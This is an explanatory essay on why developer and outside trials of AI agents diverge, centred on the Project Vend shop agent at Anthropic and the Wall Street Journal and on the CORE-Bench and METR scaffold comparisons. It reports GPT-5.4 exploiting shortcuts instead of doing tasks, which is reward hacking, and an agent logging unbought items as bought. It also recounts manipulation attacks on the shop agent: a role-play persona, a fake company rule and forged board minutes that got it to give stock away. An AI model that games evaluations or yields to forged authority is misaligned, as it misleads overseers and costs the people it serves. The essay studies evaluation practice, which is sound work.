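# Why agent trials run by developers and outside testers diverge

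## What an agent trial measures and who runs it

Developers and outside testers often reach opposite conclusions about what is nominally the same AI agent. The developer reports that the agent does its job dependably, but then a newspaper, university group or government institute runs it and sees it fail. This happened with Project Vend, a shopkeeping agent that both Anthropic and the Wall Street Journal tried out. Outsiders can also set an agent up badly and conclude that it cannot do things it does every day for its developer.

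### The parts of a trial

An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, over many steps, to reach a goal. It might look up an order, issue a refund and then write to the customer. To do this, the model needs a scaffold (many engineers say "harness"), which is the software that gives it instructions, tools and memory. The scaffold runs the model in a loop, returning the result of each action before the model picks the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from the company that makes the Claude models, points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

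A trial is a test or deployment of an agent from which somebody draws conclusions. (In Anthropic's guide, "trial" means a single attempt at a single task, which other researchers call a run.) Every trial has an environment, which is the database, website or shop in which the agent acts, and a grader, which is the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt counts as a success. The choice of grader can change the result. If a flight-booking agent tells the customer that the flight is booked when no reservation exists, a grader that reads only the conversation would pass the attempt, while one that checks the airline's database would fail it.

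The user mix is the proportion of cooperative, careless, probing and hostile people among those who deal with an agent. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal innovation department (ISED), notes that some evaluations represent a typical user, while others represent an expert or malicious one. In many laboratory tests, a second model plays the customer instead of a person.

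A result depends on the model, scaffold, environment, users and grader together, so changing any of the others can change the result a lot even when the model stays the same. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives several examples. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the budget in a test of hacking skill from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), performance rose by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the largest budget the institute tried. A stricter grader can change a result by a similar amount. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. It first estimated about 13 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited a shortcut instead of doing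 the work in some of the successful runs, and without those runs the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI has an interest in making this argument because a poor scaffold makes its models look weak, but the GPT-5.4 example makes its own model look weaker.

An engineer who examines each component separately might find nothing broken in a system that still fails. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, the technician believes it, and the repair goes wrong. They conclude that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions (including the intended users), and evidence for the exact configuration in use. If somebody later changes a prompt, a tool or a policy, the old evidence may no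 longer hold.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same rule for the outside bodies that some US states have begun to recognise as AI evaluators. A finding would cover a defined service, with its version, tools, users and human oversight written down. It would not cover a developer, a model family or a brand, and it would not carry over automatically to a different workflow or set of customers. This is stricter than how most people talk about AI products. A trial can show, for example, that one version of a model, with specific tools and customers, handled refunds correctly for six weeks, but it can't show that the model is dependable.

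### Capability and reliability

Two testers can run the same setup and still disagree because one is measuring the agent's capability and the other its reliability. Capability is how well an agent performs at its best, while reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely it performs.

If an agent succeeds on three runs in four and the runs are independent, it will succeed at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time, but on all three only about 42% of the time. Both figures are valid measures of the agent. It is an excellent tool for a programmer who needs one working solution and can throw away the others, but too unreliable for a shop that owes three customers correct refunds.

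Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to pin the idea down. The group, at Princeton University, looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge their machines, and came away with four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing when it gets the same task again. The group counts the route and the cost as well as the result, so an agent that spends 1,000 tokens on a request one day and 50,000 on the identical request the next loses marks even if both answers are right.
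- Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change in ways that shouldn't matter: a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", a database returns its fields in a new order, a tool times out.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its record. Of the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence, it should get about 80% right, and its confidence should be higher on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong.
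- Safety, in a deliberately narrow sense, is how often the agent breaks a rule such as "verify the customer's identity first", and how much damage follows when it does.

None of the four covers deliberate attacks. Rabanser and colleagues consider only natural variation and accidental faults, so a good score on their scale is weak evidence of how an agent will perform when people try to break it.

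The part of consistency that matters most for comparing two trials is outcome consistency, which has a simple formula. Run each task several times and let p be the share of runs that succeed. Then

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². The measure is demanding, since a task scores 0.64 at p = 0.9, only 0.25 at p = 0.75, and 0 when the agent succeeds half the time. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves a refund on three attempts out of five and denies the same refund on the other two, which gives it a score of 0.04 on that task.

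An agent that fails every time gets a consistency score of 1, the maximum, because its results never vary. Consistency should therefore be read alongside accuracy. For example, two agents might both succeed on 60% of runs over ten tasks. One always completes the same six tasks and always fails the other four, so its consistency is 1 and its owner can give those four tasks to a person. The other has a 60% chance of success on every task, so its owner can't tell in advance which runs will fail.

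The number of runs also affects the consistency score. With five runs per task, an agent whose true chance of success is one half will sometimes get four or five matching results by luck, which raises its expected score from 0 to 0.2. A tester who runs an agent five times per task will therefore tend to report somewhat higher consistency than one who runs the same agent fifty times.

Rabanser and colleagues applied their measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five runs per task on two benchmarks, one covering airline customer service and the other general research and file handling. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy had risen considerably but overall reliability had improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many still had trouble when the instructions were rephrased. The group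 used a single scaffold for each benchmark, and the newest of the 15 models date from mid-2026, so the exact scores will become outdated. The distinction between capability and reliability should remain useful for longer, since a developer can truthfully report a large gain in capability while customers notice hardly any gain in reliability.

### Degrees of independence

In a developer-run trial, the developer of the model or agent designs the test, runs it and reports the result. In an outside trial, someone else runs it, with or without the developer's help. Real trials range from a developer working alone to a tester with no tie to the developer.

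Anthropic's early work on Claude Code, its coding agent, is close to the developer-only end of the range. The company began with feedback from employees and outside users, then wrote automated tests for narrow behaviors such as concision and file edits, and later for habits such as over-engineering. The strength of such trials is that the developer knows the system as well as anyone, and it can choose the tasks without outside approval.

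A developer may instead hire a partner, which brings its own staff and reputation. Kalkar and colleagues count Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, which has set up an evaluation practice, among the assessments that AI companies commission and pay for.

Developers can also invite outside evaluators to work inside their systems without employing them. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first time an outside evaluator worked inside a leading developer's systems in this way. It also cautions that a developer may be more willing to issue one-off invitations when it expects favourable results. Invited evaluators also face limits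 on access. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated an incident at OpenAI in summer 2026, they had six days on site and could not query the model involved.

In a joint exercise, several organisations share the work. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes one in which government institutes from Singapore, the UK, Kenya and six other members of an international network tested agents together. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. Developers were not in charge, but the participants had unequal roles. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues reviewed the published record in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) and found that Kenya's institute had written new tasks on fraud and phishing and had translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, but they found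 no record of the institute running a model.

The Princeton reliability study had almost no tie to the developers whose models it tested. Rabanser and colleagues picked the models, benchmarks and measures, and published what they found. But they thank OpenAI and Google, whose models they tested, for computing credits. There is no sign that the credits influenced the findings: the group found much the same plateau in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and singled out Anthropic's for good calibration. Still, full independence is hard to achieve when testing costs money and the companies being tested sell the computing.

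Independence is a matter of degree, because a tester can meet some of its conditions and not others. A tester may, for example, be free to publish anything but lose access the following month. Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation as work in which the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure. They add two conditions: that the evaluators can run and repeat the tests, and that they can keep doing so over time.

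Developers' own criteria are narrower. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access, and asked that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Those conditions are sensible, and METR will publish its risk assessments, but it can only examine what Anthropic lets it see. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the company controls the terms whether it invites an evaluator or pays one. The agreements a company signs can also provide less than it promised. OpenAI's chief executive pledged employee-level access in September 2026, and the company signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of the pledge.

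Most safeguards for testers' independence are borrowed from financial auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. These measures don't solve the more basic problem that a tester who works independently of the developer may lack the knowledge needed for good elicitation, which means choosing the scaffold, prompts and budget so that a model shows what it can do. OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on elicitation and asks those who measure capability to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This makes outsiders less likely to underrate the model, but it also gives OpenAI some say in how they test it.

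A tester's independence affects how far to trust a report, but it doesn't explain why two reports disagree, so a reader comparing them should look for the explanation first. The first check is whether the developer and the outsider tested the same system. If they ran different versions, or put one model in different scaffolds, their results may not conflict. The second is how the trials were graded, because a success rate means little until the reader knows what counted as success. The third is who used the agent, since it will behave differently with a patient colleague than with someone playing pranks on it. The fourth is whether people were deliberately trying to break the agent, as entrants in joint attack competitions do, because such trials don't measure how often it fails an ordinary customer. If the disagreement remains after all four checks, one of the testers may have reported badly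 or had a lucky run, and then it matters a good deal who paid for the trial, who ran it and who was free to publish.

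## The same shopkeeping agent at Anthropic and at the Wall Street Journal

On 18 December 2025, Anthropic and the Wall Street Journal each published a first-hand account of the same shopkeeping agent, Claudius. Anthropic reported that Claudius now ran small shops in the company's offices with hardly any loss-making weeks. The Journal reported that its staff had talked Claudius into giving away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, built the shop in both places, which makes these trials easier to compare than most.

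### Phase one: a month in one office

*Project Vend* (June 2025), Anthropic's first report on the experiment, covers about a month in which an agent named Claudius, built on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius looked for products on the web, set prices, kept notes on its cash flow and took requests from staff over Slack. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler, though nobody told the agent that they were the wholesaler. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

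The scaffold was thin, and Andon Labs had a first version in about three days. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund say they took almost the same code from their earlier test, in which models run a simulated vending machine, and swapped the simulated parts for real ones. They expected the agent to study which snacks sold well and adjust its orders. Instead, the staff used Slack to ask for odd things, above all tungsten cubes (small, very heavy blocks of metal), and the agent tried to supply them.

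Claudius lost money. It quoted prices for the cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them for less than it had paid. It gave discount codes to people who asked, and gave some items away. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when about 99% of the customers were Anthropic staff. The agent agreed and said it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

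Anthropic's employees were unusual customers. The company noted that they tried to make the agent, Claudius, misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. Claudius refused their orders for sensitive items and their requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but it was much worse at refusing friendly requests for discounts.

Anthropic attributed most of the mistakes to inadequate scaffolding, including the lack of better prompts and a way to track customers. It also suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. The company could improve the scaffolding with some engineering, but if that suspicion was right, the second problem lay in the model.

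### Phase two: new models, more tools and a chief executive

The December report, also titled Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes how the shop did after many changes. Anthropic moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. The inventory system now always showed what the shop had paid for each item, so the agent could see when a price was below cost. The agent also got customer records, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before placing an order. It still could not pay suppliers itself, because Anthropic wanted a person to check every purchase.

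Anthropic also made the agent follow procedures. In phase one, Claudius had answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Anthropic then prompted it to look up prices and delivery times before replying. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes became realistic, and the company counts this among the changes that helped most.

Andon Labs added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. It set sales targets, and Claudius had to report to it and ask for its approval on financial decisions. Petersson said in the Latent Space interview that Claudius wasn't prioritizing money, so Andon Labs prompted another agent very hard to focus on profit. A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom T-shirts, hats and stress balls. Andon Labs also split Claudius into parallel branches that shared some memory, because a single agent had handled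 ten simultaneous Slack conversations badly.

Anthropic reports that its shop largely eliminated weeks with a negative profit margin while expanding to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. After Seymour Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. In June 2026, Petersson told the business magazine Fortune that the Anthropic shop had been doing so well after six months that it was becoming "a bit boring" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Petersson sells this kind of work, and Anthropic's own account is more cautious.

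The discount figures look better than they are. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A full refund on a $10 item costs a shop as much as five 20% discounts, so one extra refund can cancel out the savings from refusing five such discounts. Anthropic published percentages but not the underlying counts, so outsiders can't work out the net effect. The company suggested that the shop may have begun to make money in spite of Seymour Cash, its chief executive.

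One likely reason is that Seymour Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared its blind spots. Backlund recalled that Seymour would start out strict, Claudius would reply that some customer had a difficult situation, and Seymour would then make an exception. After hours of this, the two agents tended to agree on everything. Petersson theorizes that their memory of the conversation filled up with each other's messages, which crowded out outside information, and both went back to acting like the helpful assistant the model had learned to be. Andon Labs staff sometimes woke up to find that the two had exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night.

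Part of the improvement came from the customers. Anthropic attributes the drop in unwise discounts partly to better prompts and partly to colleagues, who "had begun to tire of pressuring Claudius for deals", but it doesn't estimate how much each contributed. The profit margin would have risen somewhat even with an unchanged agent, because fewer people were asking for free things.

Those who kept trying still found plenty of weaknesses. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until someone told them about a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on what to name the new chief executive, Claudius accepted one employee's claim, made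 without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed a certain name. It then mistook the vote for an election and announced that a human employee named Mihir was now chief executive. The project's supervisors had to take back control.

Andon Labs had seen the same weaknesses elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with more than 500 users between them. People at each site usually tried to fool the agent several times a day. In one case, customers copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and convinced the agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person still had to make the final purchase. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit by then, even though Andon Labs intervened regularly. The company found that agents often recovered when its staff or a well-meaning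 customer reminded them that they were supposed to make money. An agent running an office shop therefore gets a good deal of help from the friendly people around it, which improves its results but isn't part of its code.

### Three weeks in the newsroom

By late 2025, Anthropic's staff were losing interest in tricking the agent, so the company offered the shop to the Wall Street Journal. This extended Anthropic's red teaming to an adversarial setting the company didn't control. The journalist Joanna Stern accepted in mid-November and ran the trial for three weeks.

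Stern's Wall Street Journal article *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a cabinet with a large fridge bolted to its side and a touch screen for payment. It had no locks or sensors. Customers paid on the honour system, under a security camera that Stern had fixed to the top. Stern also received the deliveries, stocked the shelves and recorded what was on them, because the agent had no other way of knowing. The agent started with a balance of $1,000.

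The newsroom began with the phase-one setup, running on Sonnet 3.7, and Stern had to approve each purchase. At first only a handful of colleagues were in the Slack channel, and Claudius refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions", turned down cigarettes because of the age limits, and objected to selling underwear.

Then Stern let in nearly 70 journalists, and the refusals began to give way. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages on persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, standing in the basement of Moscow State University. Claudius eventually went along with this and announced a two-hour event at which everything would be free. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then told the agent that it was breaking a company rule, which was plainly fake, and that it had to stop charging. It set every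 price to zero. Around the same time it ordered the PlayStation, a live fish and several bottles of wine, all of which arrived and went to the staff for nothing. By that point the shop was more than $1,000 in the red. (The article's headline puts the loss at "hundreds of dollars", perhaps because the paper returned the PlayStation.)

Stern must have approved those purchases, since they still required human approval at this stage. Stern was running an experiment and had reason to let them through to see what would happen. A shopkeeper spending their own money would probably have stopped the PlayStation purchase, as Andon Labs stopped the $5 MacBooks.

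After a week, the newsroom switched to the newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. The agent could now place orders of up to $80 on its own. Seymour ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius again rejected price cuts and special requests. Long then came back with forged documents. One was a PDF that appeared to prove the shop was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun and joy for the Journal's employees. Another contained the minutes of a board meeting that never happened, in which the board supposedly suspended Seymour's powers and halted all sales for profit.

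The agents reacted correctly at first. Claudius warned Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated, and Seymour replied that nobody should act on them until one of the supposed board members had confirmed the meeting. But after the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

The Wall Street Journal gives no separate loss for this second version. The $1,000 loss came from the first version, which is easy to miss because the article describes the whole trial as a single story. Comparing that loss with Anthropic's profitable weeks means comparing an older agent with a newer one. The older agent lost money in both places, so the two trials agree on that version. They disagree on the version with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, which was doing well at Anthropic but ended up charging nothing at the Journal.

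### The two trials side by side

The table compares phase two at Anthropic with the whole of the newsroom trial.

| | Anthropic's offices, phase two | Wall Street Journal newsroom | Same or different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Sonnet 4.0, later Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 3.7 for about a week, then Sonnet 4.5 | Same in the newsroom's later weeks |
| Scaffold | Cost and customer records, browser, required procedures, Seymour Cash and Clothius, added over time | The phase-one setup, then the phase-two setup with Seymour Cash | Similar in the later weeks, but the exact versions are unpublished |
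| Number of users | Staff in three cities, with no count published | Nearly 70 journalists | Unknown |
| Users' motives | Real shopping, plus pranks and tests that became rarer | Haggling, pranks and deliberate attacks, at Anthropic's invitation | Different |
| Duration | Several months | Three weeks | Different |
| Repairs by the developer | Continual changes to prompts, tools and design | One planned upgrade, and no others in Stern's account | Different |
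| Physical controls | Fridges and shelves that staff could take from without paying | Unlocked cabinet with a camera | Similar |
| Control of purchases | A person checked every purchase | Stern approved every purchase at first, then the agent could spend up to $80 an order | Different in the later weeks |
| What counted as success | Weekly profit margin, all shops combined | No fixed measure; Stern went by losses, giveaways and odd behaviour | Different |

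The last row matters because a bad afternoon at one shop may have little effect on a weekly margin that combines several. If a customer at Anthropic had got every price in the London shop down to zero for an hour, and a supervisor had then restored the prices, the week could still have ended in profit. At the Wall Street Journal, that hour would have been the most newsworthy part of the story. Anthropic's report includes embarrassing incidents as anecdotes alongside the figures, but doesn't give their frequency.

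The scaffold row is also less certain than it looks. Anthropic says it gave the Journal the setups from both phases, but also that the phases weren't clearly separated because it kept changing the design throughout. "Phase two" therefore covers several months of slightly different systems, and the newsroom had one of them, or something close to it, for about two weeks.

### Anthropic's explanations and Stern's reading

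Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that the agent collapsed because its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at one time, had filled up. As instructions, conversations and records pile up in the window, the model more easily loses track of its goals and rules. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, added another explanation.

This explanation is plausible. Backlund said that in Andon Labs' early simulations, models tended to break down when their context was very full. It also fits the order of events with the forged minutes, since the agents spotted the forgery at once and gave in only after a long exchange. But nobody has published the logs or tried the same forgery on a fresh copy of the agent, so for now it's a reasonable guess. How full the context gets also depends partly on the users. Seventy people sending the agent a stream of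 arguments will fill its context much faster than a few colleagues who want snacks. If the explanation is right, it describes how the journalists' pressure worked, and is consistent with the view that the journalists made the difference.

Graham said that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails (protections against misuse) than the models Anthropic offers to the public. This matters for whether a commercial product would fail in the same way, but it doesn't explain why the two trials differed, because Anthropic's shops also lacked the extra protection. The company says it added no sophisticated defences against manipulation in either phase. Such defences might not have saved the Journal's shop, since a filter for dangerous requests might not flag a request for free snacks.

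Stern saw the trial as "a complete disaster". Her article presents the two agents as a case study in how inadequate and easily distracted such software can be. Graham treated the same events as a list of things to fix, praised the journalists as red teamers, and said that earlier models would have done far worse.

Stern and Anthropic hardly disagree about whether the agent was ready for ordinary workplaces. In its report, Anthropic answers "Not quite" to the question of whether Claudius could now run a vending machine in someone else's office, and says that the agents still needed a great deal of human support. The report's main claim is that the agent had become much better at dealing with customers who act in good faith, an ability the newsroom trial barely tested.

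Graham's claim about progress is harder to check. The newsroom also tried an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7, and customers got both versions to give everything away. The newer one recognised a forgery and resisted for a time, which is some improvement, but Stern doesn't record how long either version lasted under comparable pressure. The run of profitable weeks in Anthropic's offices is better evidence, though the other changes in the table may also explain it.

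Both organisations also had something to gain from a funny story. The blog post *Prepare for That Stupid World* (Ploum, 2025) calls the article pure advertising for the newspaper and Anthropic, because it leaves people thinking that AI is amusing and merely needs improvement. That seems too harsh, since the article shows Anthropic's product being fooled by a homemade PDF. But it is a fair reminder that Anthropic chose the newsroom and expected the agent to struggle there.

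### Which causes the trials can separate

Two differences in the table, the agent's power to spend $80 without asking and the unlocked cabinet, can't explain the second collapse. The spending power doesn't explain it because the pricing failed, and Claudius could set prices in both places. The cabinet doesn't explain it because a customer who takes a bag of crisps isn't stealing once the agent has set the price to zero, and a lock that opens on payment would have let everybody in.

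The newer model doesn't fully explain Anthropic's good results either. The newsroom's second version also had Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, yet it stopped charging customers. Something about the setting must also have mattered, unless the newsroom had a noticeably worse build of the agent or was unlucky.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from the newsroom's first days. With the same model, instructions and cabinet, Claudius refused to buy a PlayStation while a handful of people were in the channel, then bought one after nearly 70 had joined. This suggests that the users made the difference, but Stern's decision to open the channel changed several things at once. The agent had more customers, who were willing to spend hours on it, and some of them were very good at getting people to talk. Its context window was also filling up. Even if the new users were no more skilled than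 the first few, having more of them gave more chances for one to persuade the agent.

The trials can't separate these effects from one another. They also can't show how much of Anthropic's result came from milder customers and how much from constant maintenance, because the office shops had both. Supervisors stepped in when the vote produced a human chief executive, but Stern doesn't describe anyone doing the same after the forged board meeting. With the same supervision, the newsroom shop might have returned to normal prices by the afternoon.

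The newsroom's two versions are no easier to compare with each other. The model, the tools, the chief executive and the spending limit all changed at once, and the journalists used what they had learned in the first week. Long already knew that the agent would respond to an elaborate story. The newer agent may have been stronger than the first even though it failed, because it faced a more practised attacker.

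A later newsroom trial makes two of the causes slightly easier to tell apart. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tried to break a newer Andon Labs agent, Vendo, whose job was to buy supplies for attendees. Lichtenberg reports that one editor used Claude to write a fake letter on hotel letterhead, which named senior staff and told the agent to treat a request as official. Vendo rejected the letter and also refused to buy firearms or marijuana. But it lost track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived at once, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the event.

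So an agent can resist a forged document and still fail under a heavy load, which suggests that the Journal's trial combined two problems. The comparison is loose, because Vendo had a different job and fewer users, and Lichtenberg doesn't name the model Vendo used. A single forged letter is also a much easier test than a reporter's second attempt with a set of board minutes.

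## Checking whether two trials tested the same system

To check whether two trials tested the same system, a reader should compare the exact model version, the scaffold, the tools, the token budget, the number of tries, the safeguards, and whether the agent acted in a simulation or on real systems. Differences in several of these usually shift the result in a predictable direction.

### The model version

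Newer models usually do better in the same scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that one coding scaffold, SWE-agent, solved 49.0% of its tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with the later Claude Opus 4. An outside trial that ran on last year's model, or on a cheaper one from the same family, will therefore tend to underrate the agent the developer now sells, as the newsroom's first week on the older setup did.

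Two trials may name the same model but test different versions. Some names are aliases, which a provider can point at a newer model without telling anyone. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, used dated versions where they existed, but Google's preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. A developer may also have tested a version that it never released. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5 and released the one that did slightly worse on its alignment tests, because employees found it much more usable. Results from the other version would have slightly overstated how well the released model did on those tests.

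The version also includes the reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts. More reasoning tends to help on hard tasks but costs more. Starace switched reasoning off for every model to stay within budget, so the study's scores are probably lower than the same models would reach in normal use.

### The CORE-Bench case

A team at Princeton University runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests many companies' models on the same tasks in the same scaffolds so that people can compare the models fairly. One of its benchmarks, CORE-Bench, measures whether an agent can reproduce the results of published papers in computer science, social science and medicine. In the hard version, the agent gets a paper's code and data and has to install whatever the code needs, run the code, and answer questions about the output.

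In late November 2025 the team published a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, the team's standard scaffold. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code. The team spent three days checking and published its findings in December as *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The model scored 78% in Claude Code, and 95% after the team corrected some mistakes by the automatic grader and dropped a task whose data was no longer online.

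The jump from 42% to 95% therefore reflects both a change of scaffold and hand-corrected scoring. *CORE-Bench Hard*, the public leaderboard, gives a hand-corrected score only for the Claude Code run, so the fair comparison between scaffolds is 42% with Claude Code's uncorrected 78%. That is a difference of 36 points for the same model on the same tasks. Claude Code was also cheaper, at $87 for the whole benchmark, while the runs that scored 42% cost more than $150 each. Anyone who had read only the November result would have concluded that Opus 4.5 usually fails at these tasks.

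Other models gained less from the switch, and Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code. Half a year later, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on CORE-Bench v1.1. This corrected version of the benchmark fixed the known errors, closed off shortcuts and added ten new tasks.

| Model | Benchmark | In CORE-Agent | In the developer's scaffold | Gain from the developer's scaffold |
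|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Original | 33% | 47% (Claude Code) | 14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Original | 51% | 42% (Claude Code) | −9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Original | 44% | 62% (Claude Code) | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 42% | 78% (Claude Code) | 36 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | v1.1 | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) | 8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | v1.1 | 100% | 92.3% (Claude Code) | −8 points |
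| GPT-5.4 | v1.1 | 51.3% | 94.9% (Codex) | 44 points |

Some of these gaps may have other causes. The leaderboard lists the CORE-Agent scores of the two Sonnet models under high reasoning, but gives no reasoning level for their Claude Code runs. On v1.1, the Opus models could think at length in Claude Code but not in CORE-Agent. v1.1 also has only 39 tasks, so gaps of 8 points in either direction could be due to chance. The GPT-5.4 gap is far too large to be due to chance, and both GPT-5.4 runs used medium reasoning.

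The Princeton team was unsure why Opus 4.5 had gained so much, and offered two hypotheses. Anthropic might have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, might hinder stronger ones.

The later results fit neither hypothesis neatly. Opus 4.6 got everything right in CORE-Agent, where it should have done badly if detailed instructions always held back stronger models. GPT-5.4 did very well in OpenAI's Codex, which tuning would explain, but it also scored 84.6% in OpenCode, a scaffold that OpenAI didn't make (though at a higher reasoning setting). Most of its 44-point gap therefore seems to come from a poor match with CORE-Agent.

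Nadgir and colleagues read the logs to see how that poor match showed up in the runs. When a paper's code crashed, agents that found the cause and fixed it got the right answer 95% of the time, while agents that gave up on the code and wrote their own version did so 68% of the time. Models running in Codex repaired the code in 82% of cases, compared with only 49% in CORE-Agent. GPT-5.4 also read its answer from an image of a chart in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex. Reading the chart worked well when the code had run properly, but only about half the time when the agent resorted to it after a failure.

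Two different systems can get the same score. On v1.1, Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the results differed on 31% of the tasks. A customer who switched from one to the other would therefore see different tasks fail.

### When the developer's scaffold makes no difference

The developer's own scaffold did better on CORE-Bench, but that may not hold for every test. In February 2026, METR checked this on its own measure, the length of task that a model can complete. It usually runs models in one of two general-purpose scaffolds. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees what happened and acts again. Triframe requests advice before every step, generates several possible actions and carries out the highest-rated one. METR compared Opus 4.5 in ReAct with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe with GPT-5 in Codex.

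Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on which tasks happened to be in the test. The researcher draws a new set of tasks at random from the original ones, so that some appear more than once and others drop out, and then recalculates the result. After many draws, the share that each side wins shows how secure its lead is. Here, 50.7% is practically a tie. The 14.5% favors Triframe, METR's own scaffold, but by the usual standard one side would have to win about 97.5% of the draws for the difference to be statistically significant.

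METR checked whether its tests had been unfair to the companies' products. It marked as correct some right answers that its grader had rejected over stray spaces or line breaks. It gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and the preliminary result barely changed. It conceded that its versions of Claude Code and Codex were still "rough around the edges", and that the specialised model GPT-5-Codex might do better in Codex than GPT-5 did.

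Part of the explanation is probably that programmers normally check in on Claude Code and Codex as the work goes on, while METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more, although there was no user to respond, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes kept following its list of steps after the plan had turned out badly.

METR and Princeton both tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, so the difference in their results must come from the tasks or from the scaffolds they compared with Claude Code. METR's scaffolds seem to have suited the models well. Its preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe and that the opposite was true of GPT-5, so METR compared Claude Code and Codex each with the better of its two scaffolds for that model. An outside tester doesn't have to use the developer's scaffold, but should show that its own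 works about as well with the model being tested.

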